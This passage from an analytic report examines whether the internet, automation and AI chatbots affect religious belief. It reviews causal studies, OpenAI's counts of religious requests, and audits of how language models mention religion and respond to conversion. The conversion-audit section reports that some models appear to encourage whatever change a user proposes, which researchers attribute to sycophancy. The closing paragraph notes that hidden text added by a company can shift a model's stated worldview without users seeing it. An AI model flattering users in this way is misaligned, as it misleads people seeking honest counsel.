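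Education and wealth could also affect both internet use and religion. Downey adjusted for both, and found that income made little difference above the lowest bracket. But statistical adjustment can't remove every difference between people or places, and the remaining differences can reverse a result. Becker, Nagler and Woessmann, in *Education Promoted Secularization*, studied German cities from 1890 to 1930. Cities with more pupils in advanced schools had higher Protestant church attendance. But when they followed the same cities over time, which removed the effect of permanent differences between them, they found that attendance later fell in cities where education expanded. Comparing internet users with non-users at one moment is therefore weak evidence of the internet's effect on religion.

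Roberts analysed values surveys from many countries between 1989 and 2020 and found that rising education, urban living and existential security did not predict falling religiosity (reported in Hedrih, 2025, *Modern social conditions are not the cause of decrease in religiosity*). This counts against Norris and Inglehart's security theory, at least over a few decades. It also means that growing prosperity isn't an obvious explanation for a decline that coincided with the spread of the internet.

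### Newer studies and broadband roll-outs

Internet use may have no single effect on religion because it now covers so many activities. The sociologists Jennifer Laderi and Jeremy Uecker used data from the 2021 Baylor survey to examine several of these activities separately. According to Religion Watch's *Current Research* (2025), online gaming was associated with atheist or agnostic beliefs, while social media use was associated with more scripture reading and attendance at services. Laderi says in The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigerian scholar at Baylor University investigates the changing nature of religion* that the internet "is not a monolithic force". The social media result may partly reflect the survey's timing, because many congregations had moved their services and announcements online during the pandemic. The study also doesn't establish whether gaming leads people to doubt or whether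 people who already doubt are more drawn to gaming.

Some people say the internet has made them more religious. In an early Pew Research Center survey of Americans who looked for religious material online, 15% said it had contributed to their commitment to their faith, as did 26% of the most active seekers. The survey doesn't measure the internet's effect on people who weren't looking for religion. But even if the average effect were near zero, some people could have become more devout and others less.

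Chang (2026), in *Substitution Effect of Virtual Communities for Religious Communities on Social Capital*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, reaches a different conclusion from McClure about religious practice. Using General Social Survey data from 2000 to 2019, Chang found that internet use was associated with less church attendance and less daily prayer, and that the displacement was stronger among people aged 35 and over. Chang used both ordinary comparisons and instrumental variables, the method Rubin applied to distance from Mainz, which has the same weakness here. The age pattern makes more sense if the internet mainly takes up time than if it mainly changes the minds of the young, because older people had more churchgoing to lose.

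A better test would use the uneven arrival of fast internet, as Olken used uneven television reception in Java. In Britain, broadband speed used to depend on how far a home was from the telephone exchange, and economists found that people with faster connections became less involved in volunteering and political parties. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya's *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* compared regions that received mobile broadband at different times, using interviews with 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. Approval of governments fell as 3G arrived, but only where the internet was uncensored. This suggests that what people could read mattered, not just how much time they spent on their phones.

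No comparable roll-out study seems to exist for religious belief, but one looks feasible. The Gallup World Poll, which Guriev and colleagues used, also includes a question on whether religion is an important part of people's daily life. Researchers could match the answers to the same maps of 3G coverage. Until someone does, the internet's causal effect on religion remains largely unknown.

The closest roll-out study, *Shifting the Value of Norms*, reports that fast internet in Nigeria reduced both female genital cutting and support for it. The internet apparently did this by weakening the stigma around premarital sex, not through online campaigning against cutting. Many communities believed that cutting discouraged sex before marriage, so families had less reason to continue the custom once the stigma weakened. The small families in Brazilian soap operas also changed a custom without arguing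 against it. AI advisors could weaken a religious practice by making the problem it addresses seem less serious, as the internet did with cutting.

### Automation and belief in God

In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues proposed that robots and AI reduce religiosity even among people who never discuss religion with a machine. They supported this with four observational studies and an experiment.

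The first study compared the number of industrial robots in each of 68 countries from 2006 to 2019 with the share of people who told the Gallup World Poll that religion was important in their daily life. This share fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many robots and hardly changed in countries with few. The difference was modest and only just statistically significant, but it remained after adjustments for wealth, population, electricity access, mobile phones and attitudes to personal choice in matters such as divorce and abortion. Jackson and colleagues name Singapore, Iceland, Chile and South Korea as examples of rapid decline, but Iceland and Chile have few industrial robots.

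The association also looks similar for robots in farming, construction or mining and robots in factories. Few people see a mining robot, so the robot count may be a proxy for some broader feature of industrial economies.

In their second study, Jackson and colleagues compared 110 US metropolitan areas, using data from more than a million respondents between 2008 and 2016. Areas where the number of robots grew quickly from 2010 to 2015 became less religious, again by about 3% per decade, while areas with slow growth did not. This comparison is more convincing because American cities differ from each other less than countries such as Japan and Pakistan do. But robots also replace workers, and the model did not properly separate the effect of job losses from that of automation itself. It included each area's unemployment rate, but Jackson and colleagues could not get the model to work when they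 let the effect of unemployment on religion change over time.

The third study followed individuals in the New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study, which surveyed 69,021 people at least once between 2009 and 2020; 46,680 of them reported their religion more than once. Research assistants matched each person's job to a rating of how important programming is in that occupation, taken from an American database. Jackson and colleagues used this rating to represent exposure to AI. People whose rating was one standard deviation above the average had 45% lower odds of believing in God, and the link remained after adjustments for age, gender, income, politics and the importance of biology, chemistry, mathematics and medicine in their work.

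That comparison could mean that unbelievers are more likely to become programmers. The most informative result comes from 5,542 people who took part in at least six rounds, because it shows whether a person's belief changed when their job did. These people were less likely to believe in God when their jobs involved more programming, but this effect was only about a quarter as large as the difference between people in the same analysis. Most of the link therefore seems to reflect who goes into programming. Programming is also a doubtful measure of exposure to AI, since a web developer in 2010 did a lot of programming but probably used very little AI.

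The fourth study took place at an Indonesian food manufacturer that was introducing AI. Its 238 participants, mostly Muslim, filled in three questionnaires a week apart. Those who reported using AI more in the first week described religion as less important, and practised it less, in the second. Jackson and colleagues adjusted for how religious people had been at the start and interpreted the remaining link as a decline. But they measured religiosity with different questions in the two weeks, and the first set of answers barely predicted the second. The adjustment therefore can't have removed much of the existing difference between workers who used AI and those who didn't.

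In the experiment, 1,371 people read about three advances, either in AI or in other science, and rated whether reading about each one strengthened their religious conviction and made them feel closer to God. The AI group scored 0.71 points lower on a seven-point scale, and among religious participants the gap was 1.05 points. One of the AI texts was about ChatGPT, and one of the science texts explained photosynthesis. A believer can easily see photosynthesis as evidence of God's design, so the science texts may have raised conviction rather than the AI texts lowering it. The experiment can't show which happened because it had no group that read about something neutral.

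### Why people might turn less to gods

Jackson and colleagues start from the practical uses of religion. People have long consulted shamans about the weather, the sex of an unborn child or the cure for an illness, and Christians pray more when they fall ill or run short of money. If a machine can forecast a storm or diagnose a disease, people have less reason to ask for supernatural help, so they pray less often and take part in fewer rituals. Their children and neighbours then see fewer signs of sincere devotion, which makes them less likely to believe, and people's own faith may weaken as they stop practising it.

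This argument resembles the security theory, but it depends on what people think technology can do as well as on how safe they are. It also has to explain why AI would weaken religion when religion survived the steam engine, antibiotics and satellite weather forecasts. Jackson accepts, in an account by Chicago Booth, the business school where he works, that earlier research doesn't show science causing the strong "disenchantment of the world" that the German sociologist Max Weber expected. Jackson and colleagues think AI is different because people credit it with almost supernatural powers. After a day-long seminar on AI, for example, 76 business executives were more inclined to say that AI lets humans "break" the laws of nature.

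One objection is that people use technology and religion together. A patient can take medicine and also pray for it to work, and anthropologists often find that people see God or spirits as the ultimate reason a technology succeeds. People also look to religion for purpose, moral guidance and company. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that religion might survive as a moral institution, partly because people dislike letting machines make moral decisions. That dislike could weaken as more people ask AI advisors about divorce, guilt or the care of a dying parent.

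The data also fit the proposed mechanism poorly. Jackson and colleagues write that automation should impress people less when it resembles an assembly line. But their first two studies, which supply most of the three million respondents, measure industrial robots, which are unlikely to strike anyone as godlike. If these robots do accompany religious decline, job losses, migration or changes in local culture seem more likely reasons than awe at the machines. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that technical jobs keep people's attention on how things work rather than on why they exist.

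### Since 2023

No independent team appears to have published a replication or detailed rebuttal of the automation results. All the observational data except the Indonesian survey end by 2020, so they can't reflect any effect of ChatGPT and its successors. The theory predicts a larger effect now, because an AI advisor responds directly to the troubles that people used to pray about.

American religion has nevertheless held roughly steady since 2020. This doesn't refute Jackson and colleagues, because a decline of 3% per decade amounts to less than two points in six years, too little for Pew's surveys to detect. But if AI advisors had made the decline five times as fast from the end of 2022, it would have reached about six points by now, and Pew would probably have noticed. The plateau also leaves open whether internet use reduces religiosity, because nearly all American adults were online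 by 2020. If going online did lead many of them away from religion, most of that effect could have come earlier.

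## Who asks AI about religion, and what they ask

Conversations with AI advisors can affect religious belief only if religion comes up, or if it doesn't come up when a friend or a priest would have raised it. In October 2026, OpenAI published an estimate that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had received about 70 million requests about religion a week between September 2025 and September 2026.

### The requests OpenAI counted

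About 45% of the requests concerned Islam and 34% Christianity, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). The table compares OpenAI's percentages with Pew Research Center's estimates of how many followers each religion had in 2020:

| | Share of religion requests | Requests a week | Followers worldwide | Weekly requests per 1,000 followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
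| Islam | 45% | 31.5 million | 2.0 billion | 16 |
| Christianity | 34% | 23.8 million | 2.3 billion | 10 |
| Hinduism | 4% | 2.8 million | 1.2 billion | 2 |
| Judaism | 2% | 1.4 million | 15 million | 93 |
| Buddhism | 1% | 0.7 million | 320 million | 2 |

People probably don't ask only about their own religion. If they did, the figure for Judaism would mean almost one request a week for every ten Jews in the world, children included. Christians reading the Hebrew Bible, students and people following the news from Israel probably send many of these requests. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* also mentions that some people may be learning about other faiths.

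Islam's lead probably has something to do with where ChatGPT is growing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that user numbers have grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia, and that Arabic is one of the three leading languages after English. Islamic law also covers many details of prayer, fasting, food and finance. Muslims have long asked scholars about these details, and they can also ask a chatbot, for example, whether a missed day of fasting has to be made up later.

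Requests about Islam rose around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and requests about Christianity rose around Easter. This suggests many of the people asking were preparing to observe the holiday, although teachers and curious neighbours presumably ask more at those times too.

The most common purpose was studying religious texts, which accounted for 22 million requests a week. Another 16 million were about practices and holidays, and a similar number were about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Nearly half of the messages about Christianity concerned Bible passages, and 13% concerned worship, sermons or church practices.

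Requests about beliefs, meaning and guidance matter most for religious change, but the category is mixed. It could include a student asking what Catholics teach about purgatory, a widow wondering whether she will see her husband again, and a man who can't forgive his father. The widow may well change her mind about something because of the answer, while the student may have no personal stake in it.

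According to Christian Today, OpenAI says that AI should not become an arbiter of religious truth and concludes that believers use it to understand their religion better, not as a substitute for it. The published figures don't support a conclusion that strong. A request to explain a passage in Romans doesn't show whether the person is a Christian, whether they would otherwise have asked a pastor, or what they believed a month later. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in reassuring religious customers.

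Smaller religions are hard to find in the figures. In *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, written for the Pagan news site The Wild Hunt, Tejeda y Moreno (2026) objects that the report doesn't make clear how OpenAI recognizes and counts requests about modern Paganism and witchcraft. If OpenAI's categories don't overlap, 14% of the requests, or almost ten million a week, fall outside the five religions in the table. Some Pagan requests may be missing from the total, because software that sorts messages by topic could easily file a question about herbs for a solstice ritual under gardening.

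The same problem affects metaphysical belief in general, because people who ask whether consciousness survives death, whether their horoscope means anything or whether the universe is a simulation may not mention a religion. The figures are therefore more useful for questions about organized religion than for the beliefs about souls and fate that many unaffiliated people hold.

### What share of all messages this is

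Seventy million requests a week is a small part of what people send to ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) reported about 2.6 billion messages a day on individual accounts in mid-2025, or 18 billion a week, of which 70 million is 0.4%. Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) gives more than 3 billion messages a day for August 2025, including business and school accounts, which lowers the share to 0.33%.

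Both totals date from before the period that OpenAI analysed, and ChatGPT has grown a lot since. It was close to a billion weekly users in mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), and it had 1.2 billion by late September, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). In mid-2025 about 700 million users each sent around 26 messages a week. If people still send that many, the share at the end of the period was

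70 million ÷ (1.2 billion × 26) = 0.22%

Over the whole year, with a little under a billion users on average, the share was closer to 0.3%. The true share could be lower, because OpenAI finds that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. It could also be higher, if OpenAI counted a long exchange about one psalm as a single request.

This averages about one religious request a week for every fourteen users, but the requests are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If each person who asked about religion sent five requests that week, 14 million people asked, or roughly 1.5% of users.

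### Why another estimate is so much higher

The Consortium for Evaluation of Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI, 2026) estimates that religious queries made up roughly 5% of a public dataset of millions of chatbot conversations, according to the Economist article *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*. This is roughly 12 to 23 times the share that OpenAI's figures imply. CEFE-AI is a group of universities that builds tests of how AI systems represent religions.

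Part of the gap may come from what each organisation counted. Suppose religion comes up in 5% of conversations, but in only one out of ten messages in each of them. A count of conversations that includes any mention of religion would give 5%, while a count of messages would give 0.5%. The definition of "religious" matters just as much. A short story about a nun or an essay on the Crusades might count in one analysis and not in the other.

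People whose conversations end up in public datasets also differ from ordinary users. The conversations in WildChat, a well-known dataset, come from people who agreed to have them published in return for free access to a chatbot. This kind of offer attracts hobbyists, people who can't pay and people who want to stay anonymous. A few very active users can also supply a large part of the data.

Sorting errors could also inflate the higher figure. Researchers normally use software to label conversations because there are millions of them. If 1% of conversations are really about religion, and the software finds all of these but wrongly flags 4% of the rest, the measured share will be about 5%. Bogus respondents inflated the British estimate of young churchgoers in much the same way.

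OpenAI's number is probably more reliable for ChatGPT, because the company can sample from all of its traffic. The 5% estimate may be closer to how often religion comes up at all when people talk to chatbots.

Neither number includes conversations in which religion could have come up but didn't. Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. That was about 350 million messages a week in mid-2025, five times the number of religious requests that OpenAI now reports. The Brazilian soap operas influenced family size by presenting a way of life. If AI advisors influence belief in the same way, by presenting a life in which religion hardly figures, they would do it mainly in conversations where religion doesn't come up, and a count of religious requests would miss most of the exposure.

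### What surveys add

Surveys can show who asks AI about religion, which OpenAI's published figures don't. In *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons*, a September report for the American broadcaster NPR, DeRose (2026) described people who turn to AI for religious or spiritual reasons as "a small but devoted group". Most people use AI to be more productive. The description of a small, devoted group fits the small share of messages about religion, and it suggests that a minority of users may send a large part of them.

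A study published in May 2026 by Barna, a polling company that specializes in American Christianity, found that practising Christians use AI more than most Americans do, and that nearly half would trust it with their spiritual growth. Barna generally counts people as practising if they identify as Christian, call their faith very important and have attended a service in the past month. Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth* quotes Barna's description of a "noteworthy openness" to AI in practising Christians' personal lives.

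Practising Christians use AI more, but in the Indonesian factory survey by Jackson and colleagues, workers who used AI more were less religious. The two groups are hard to compare, because the workers were mostly Muslim and were using AI that their employer had introduced. Neither finding shows how AI affects faith. In the United States, education may partly explain why practising Christians use AI more, because graduates attend church more often than people who left school at eighteen and are also more likely to use AI.

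People who trust AI with their "spiritual growth" may have in mind anything from a plan for reading the Bible in a year to advice on whether God has forgiven them. In an earlier Barna poll, from late 2025, nearly a third of American adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor. That wording is also ambiguous, because an atheist who trusts neither can agree with it as sincerely as a churchgoer who trusts both.

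Trust in AI coexists with worry. Large majorities of the Christians surveyed were concerned that AI might misinterpret scripture, replace God or undermine spiritual leaders. Copeland, a researcher at Barna, calls this combination "genuinely confounding" in Christianity Daily's *Half of practicing Christians trust AI for spiritual growth*. It may arise because people often think a medium is safe for themselves but dangerous for others. For example, a believer who checks every answer against a study Bible may still worry about a teenager who doesn't.

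*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) reports two studies, with 695 participants in total, which found that people who were more religious were also more open to moral advice from AI, even though religious people already have scripture, clergy and a congregation to consult. A possible explanation is that they are more used to looking outside themselves for moral guidance and extend this habit to AI. Secular people who think everyone must work out right and wrong alone would have less reason to ask anyone, including an AI.

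The result complicates the suggestion by Jackson and colleagues that people's dislike of machines making moral decisions might protect religion. If religious people feel this dislike less than others do, it gives the least protection to those with the most faith to lose. But people who are open to advice may not act on it, and two studies of this size provide little evidence about Muslims in Indonesia or Hindus in India.

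### Clergy who ask

Some of the people asking are clergy, who can pass on the answers to many others. OpenAI Academy's *How pastor Ben Palka uses ChatGPT to to deepen human connections* (2026) profiles a pastor in Washington, D.C., who uses ChatGPT to get past writer's block, find new insight in a biblical passage and think about how his young congregation may respond to scripture. OpenAI chose this example to publicize its product, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. In another Barna study, which Christianity Daily cites, about 60% of church leaders used AI for personal purposes at least several times a month and 24% never used it, but personal use may not include writing sermons.

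If a pastor asks ChatGPT about a parable and uses the answer in a sermon to 200 people, OpenAI's logs contain only one or two requests. The congregation hears the interpretation from someone they trust and may never learn that an AI contributed to it. Preachers spread the contents of Reformation pamphlets in a similar way. An AI advisor could influence what a congregation believes without reducing the pastor's authority.

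Practising Christians want guidance from their pastors on how to use AI, but only about 12% of pastors feel prepared to give any, according to The Christian Post.

### Apps built for one faith

People can also ask a chatbot made for their own religion. Zheng and colleagues write that millions of people use chatbots presented as spiritual guides or even as deities. Lauren Jackson reported in the New York Times article *Finding God in the App Store* (2025) that the Christian app Bible Chat had passed 30 million downloads.

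Download counts greatly overstate use, because people abandon most of the apps they install. If one in twenty of those who downloaded Bible Chat still opened it every week, it would have 1.5 million weekly users. Even if each asked ten questions a week, the total would be 15 million, about a fifth of the religious requests ChatGPT receives in that time. Other apps would add to the total, but general-purpose advisors probably handle most questions about religion.

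Quality varies among the smaller products. When Religion Unplugged asked Cross And Faith's chatbot why God lets bad things happen to good people, it returned a 404 (page not found) error. The service tells users to check its answers against scripture and says it is meant to complement pastoral care.

Religious and general systems also overlap, so a person can use both at once. In 2024 Justin Lester, the pastor of Friendship Baptist Church in Vallejo, California, built a custom version of ChatGPT that draws on his sermons to produce materials for small groups. Other leaders in the church use it to write lessons, according to Richter's Reuters feature.

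### Why it matters who asks

A Christian might ask an AI advisor why the Gospels of Matthew and Luke give Jesus different ancestors. The advisor might mention the traditional answer, that one list follows Joseph's family and the other Mary's, and add that many scholars think the two writers arranged their lists to make theological points. This might resolve a difficulty that had bothered them for years and leave them more confident in the Bible. It might satisfy them, so that they stop taking such questions to their pastor. Or it might be the first time they have read that the Gospel writers shaped their material, and they may begin to wonder what else those writers shaped.

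If most of the people asking are believers with questions about their own scriptures, AI advisors have many more chances to affect people who are already religious than to convert atheists. The net effect on a population could be stronger or weaker belief. A small loss of confidence among hundreds of millions of believers would outweigh a large number of individual conversions, and a small gain might slow the decline in countries where faith is weakening.

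Religious authority could shift without any change in belief. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) points out that religious trust has always passed through human institutions, such as clergy, texts and communities. *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* quotes Shaza Nasheha, a 37-year-old Muslim in Singapore who often asks ChatGPT to explain Islamic concepts. Each answer may replace a conversation with a teacher who would have known her family, asked why she wanted to know and perhaps invited her to a class. Surveys that measure only belief and belonging would not detect this loss.

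OpenAI's logs would show the same request about a Bible passage whether the believer who sent it gained confidence, stopped asking the pastor or began to doubt. A one-off survey can also mislead, because devout people are more likely to ask about religion in the first place. Suppose people who ask AI about scripture used to rate the importance of their faith at 8 out of 10 and now rate it at 7.5, while everyone else has stayed at 5. A survey taken now would find the askers 2.5 points more religious than other people, which could be mistaken for evidence that AI strengthens faith, even though the askers' faith has weakened. The same problem probably affected the studies of internet use in the opposite direction, making the internet look more harmful to religion than it was.

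Researchers could avoid much of this by surveying the same people repeatedly, as the New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study already does. They would need to ask how often people consult an AI advisor about religion or personal troubles, and how often they still talk to clergy. Some doubt about cause would remain, because a change in faith may lead someone to consult AI.

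## What AI advisors say about religion

An AI advisor's effect on a person's religious beliefs depends largely on what it says, whether the person is a believer asking about scripture or a widower asking about grief without mentioning God. Researchers study these replies with audits, which put the same set of questions to AI systems and score the answers. The systems are large language models (LLMs), which companies train on huge amounts of text, and include the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Audits have tested whether models bring up religion unprompted, how they respond to people who are thinking of changing religion, and how they answer opinion surveys written for humans.

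### How often models bring up religion

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models 150 personal and ethical questions for CEFE-AI, the university consortium. The questions included how to get over depression, how to save a marriage after infidelity, and whether friends may lie to each other. None were about religion. Answers passed a lenient test if they mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader, and even meditation counted. On average, only 8.4% of answers passed.

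To find out what people expect, Wingate and colleagues surveyed 1,125 American adults. Each adult rated ten questions, which gave 11,250 ratings. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes") and measured whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices such as prayer, or leaders such as pastors and imams. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives the results for three topics as percentages:

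| | People expected religion | Models mentioned religion |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

These models have a secular default, meaning they tend to answer personal and moral questions without mentioning religion unless the user does. Wingate told Axios that the models send people to parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not to a pastor, rabbi or imam. He and his colleagues suspect that nobody planned this, because the companies' published rules for their models hardly mention religion, and they don't interpret it as hostility to religion.

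The size of the gap owes a lot to how the researchers chose the questions. They started from WildChat, the collection of volunteers' chatbot conversations, and used an AI filter to find questions that a good answer could hardly address without religion or something like it. With contributions from faith communities, this produced a pool of 343. They then kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between the models' answers and people's expectations. On those 150, the gap is a little over 40 points. If it were 43 points there and averaged 10 points on the other 193 questions, the gap for the whole pool would be

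(150 × 43 + 193 × 10) ÷ 343 = 24 points

The survey also asked what people would expect in a conversation "between two ordinary people" rather than one with a chatbot. Someone might welcome a friend's suggestion to pray but not want a chatbot to bring it up. The percentages also overstate how firm people's expectations were, since the typical rating across the pool was about 3, or "maybe".

Some of the items are factual questions, which give little reason to mention religion. One asks how old the universe is. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, answered about 13.8 billion years and explained how astronomers know. Wingate and colleagues object that it left out creation narratives and the long dialogue between cosmology and faith, but most people who ask this presumably want the number. The filter had instructions to discard factual questions, so either it missed this one or the question came from a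 contributor.

The AI judge that scored the answers may also have missed some mentions. As one example of silence on religion, Wingate and colleagues print GPT-5.4's advice to someone who regrets their mistakes of the past year. The advice ends by suggesting a therapist, a counselor, a "spiritual advisor" or a mentor. A spiritual advisor sounds like a religious leader, so the judge should have counted it as a mention.

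Wingate and colleagues conclude that models treat religion more as a philosophical topic than as a help in daily life, and mention it more readily when asked about death or truth than about grief or marriage. The table's percentages show the opposite, with grief highest and ethics lowest. How the questions were selected might explain this. If models often mention religion when people ask about the meaning of life, many of those questions would show little mismatch and be left out of the final 150.

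The finding that most models rarely raise religion is more reliable than any of the percentages, because nearly all 27 models behaved alike. Grok 4.20 was the main exception and mentioned religion noticeably more. Nobody put the same 150 questions to friends, therapists or newspaper advice columnists for comparison. If they would mention religion in 10% of their answers, people who consult an AI instead are missing very little of it, but if the figure is 40%, switching to AI would remove most of the religion that people used to encounter when they asked for advice.

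### How models respond to conversion

The models behave differently when the user brings up religion. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested for conversion asymmetry, a difference in how warmly an AI responds to joining a given religion and to leaving it. A simulated user had followed one religion all their life, now felt drawn toward another, and asked for the model's thoughts. The study used 14 religious identities, including atheism and agnosticism, which gave 182 possible conversions, counting Hindu to Sikh and Sikh to Hindu separately. Twenty models responded to every conversion, and GPT 5.4 scored the 3,640 responses from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it), with 4 as neutral.

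For each religion, *J* is a model's mean score for joining it and *L* is the mean score for leaving it. Two measures summarize how a model behaves across all 14:

Supportiveness = average of (*J* + *L* − 8)

Asymmetry = average of |*J* − *L*|

The 8 is twice the neutral score, so a model that neither encourages nor discourages people has a Supportiveness of zero. Suppose that for one religion *J* = 5.5 and *L* = 3.0. That religion contributes 5.5 + 3.0 − 8 = 0.5 to Supportiveness and 5.5 − 3.0 = 2.5 to Asymmetry. The model is only slightly encouraging overall, but it is much more favorable to people joining this religion than leaving it. A model that strongly encouraged every proposed change equally would have high Supportiveness and zero Asymmetry.

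All twenty models supported joining Catholicism more than leaving it, and supported leaving Jehovah's Witnesses more than joining. On average, the models were also favorable to the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and unfavorable to atheism and agnosticism. Compared with Catholicism, the odds that a model would support joining were 67% lower for Jehovah's Witnesses and 17% lower for atheism. The odds that it would support leaving were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses and 103% higher for atheism.

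Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change of religion, while the other models tended to encourage whatever the user proposed. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that this encouragement may reflect sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Grok 4.20 had the highest Asymmetry by far. For every religion, more than a fifth of its responses were strongly encouraging or strongly discouraging. In one reply, it suggested that a lasting attraction to Christianity might be "what Christians call grace".

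The difference *J* − *L* measures how models treat each identity relative to the others. A response about moving from Judaism to Buddhism counts toward joining Buddhism and toward leaving Judaism, so the differences for the 14 identities always add up to zero, and a positive score for Catholicism requires a negative score elsewhere. Atheism's negative score means that responses were, on the whole, warmer toward atheists drawn to a religion than toward believers drawn to atheism. Models that give secular advice about marriage or grief by default therefore don't necessarily encourage people to give up their faith.

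The scores depend on GPT 5.4's judgement, so six people independently rated 28 of the responses. Their agreement with GPT 5.4 was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and in 88% of comparisons the scores were within a point. This is good agreement, but the sample was less than 1% of the responses. The raters also knew that the study was about bias, and GPT 5.4's instructions described its task as detecting bias, so the human check can't rule out a shared tendency to find it. Human and GPT 5.4 ratings differed most for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often encouraged people to combine two faiths. GPT 5.4 tended to count this as discouraging conversion, since the old beliefs remained.

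Israelsen and colleagues decline to call the asymmetries bias. Some religions don't accept new members, and some require much more of them than others. When a Protestant felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, GPT 5.4 warned of shunning, pressure to conform and isolation if the person later disagreed. These are real problems for some people, and a friend might well mention them. But the demands of becoming a Buddhist are the same whichever model a person asks, so they don't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism while GPT 5.4, Grok 4.20 and two Chinese models strongly disfavoured it. Israelsen and colleagues infer that part of the pattern comes from post-training, when a company shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned from text.

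The consortium's publicity was less cautious. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) refers to "clear and consistent biases" and to tests of 14 models. Christianity Daily, drawing on the same announcement, reported that models most favoured agnosticism, based on how often they encouraged people to adopt each identity. They did so in about 45% of cases overall. But America (2026), a Jesuit magazine, reported that the models "somewhat disfavored" agnostics and atheists. Deseret News (2026) also described a negative attitude to agnosticism, and put the number of models at 20.

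Both descriptions can be right, because Christianity Daily's ranking covers only encouragement to join. Israelsen and colleagues found that models support people who want to become agnostic and also people who want to stop being agnostic. Some invented scores show how agnosticism can come first on one measure and do poorly on the other:

| | Joining (*J*) | Leaving (*L*) | *J* − *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
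| Agnosticism | 5.0 | 5.4 | −0.4 |
| Catholicism | 4.9 | 4.0 | +0.9 |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 2.8 | 4.6 | −1.8 |

The models' answers seem to present agnosticism as easy to adopt or drop. *J* − *L* is more useful for assessing religious change, because it would show which side gained members if equal numbers of people were considering each direction and encouragement worked.

### How models answer belief surveys

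In June 2026 The Economist gave 25 models questions from the World Values Survey, which Norris and Inglehart had used to compare rich and poor countries. The survey places populations on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with economic security to concern with personal freedom. Most models scored close to the secular, freedom-minded Western countries or further in the same direction, and OpenAI's were more secular than the respondents of any country. Grok was the exception and was more traditional than nearly all countries, according to *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes the analysis at length.

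A model can score as more secular than any country without being extremely atheist, because the axis measures more than belief in God. It usually also includes national pride, respect for authority, views on abortion and the qualities that people want children to learn. An AI has no country, so a lukewarm answer about patriotism would make it look more secular whatever its stance on religion. Country scores are also averages. Many Swedes and Japanese people are more secular than their country's average, so a model that is more secular than every national average may still resemble plenty of real people.

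A model's training text clearly affects its answers. The Economist also tested Talkie, a model trained only on writing from before 1931. Its answers rated God as extremely important and described the model as very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested eight models from six companies with two questionnaires from psychology. One measures how far respondents see the world as good, safe, enticing and alive. The "alive" scale comes closest to religion, because it covers whether the world is animate and intentional or mechanical and indifferent. The models scored below the average of 5,171 human respondents on all four scales, and the gap was largest for "alive". Most of those respondents were English-speaking Americans who had chosen to take part, so a comparison with people in Nigeria or India could give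 different results.

Post-training may be one reason for the gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model scored within the human range on "good", "safe" and "alive" before post-training, but below it afterward. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in many kinds of requests may come to describe the world as more dangerous. They have only one such before-and-after pair, so they can't identify which part of the training was responsible.

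The second questionnaire covers 119 positions on human nature, knowledge, morality and reality. The eight models' answers were unanimous on 53 of them, including that the highest state of consciousness transcends the ego, a view that would be unusual for a strict materialist. Their answers differed most on a few issues, including whether morality has a transcendent source, whether tradition is a source of knowledge, and whether everything has a mechanical explanation. These issues matter a great deal to religion, so the models' agreement on other subjects doesn't amount to a shared theology.

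A model's survey answers also don't reliably predict how it responds to users. Grok's answers looked traditional in The Economist's test, but Grok 4.20 responded more warmly to joining atheism and agnosticism than to leaving them, unlike several of its rivals.

### How easily the answers change

Short instructions can change some of these positions. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues told the models they were philosophers, the models' answers moved toward the view that reality is fundamentally spiritual. A 171-word text on mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and care changed more than half of the 119 positions, and moved answers toward the belief that nature is conscious. Any company that builds a chatbot on one of these models can add a text like this without its users seeing it.

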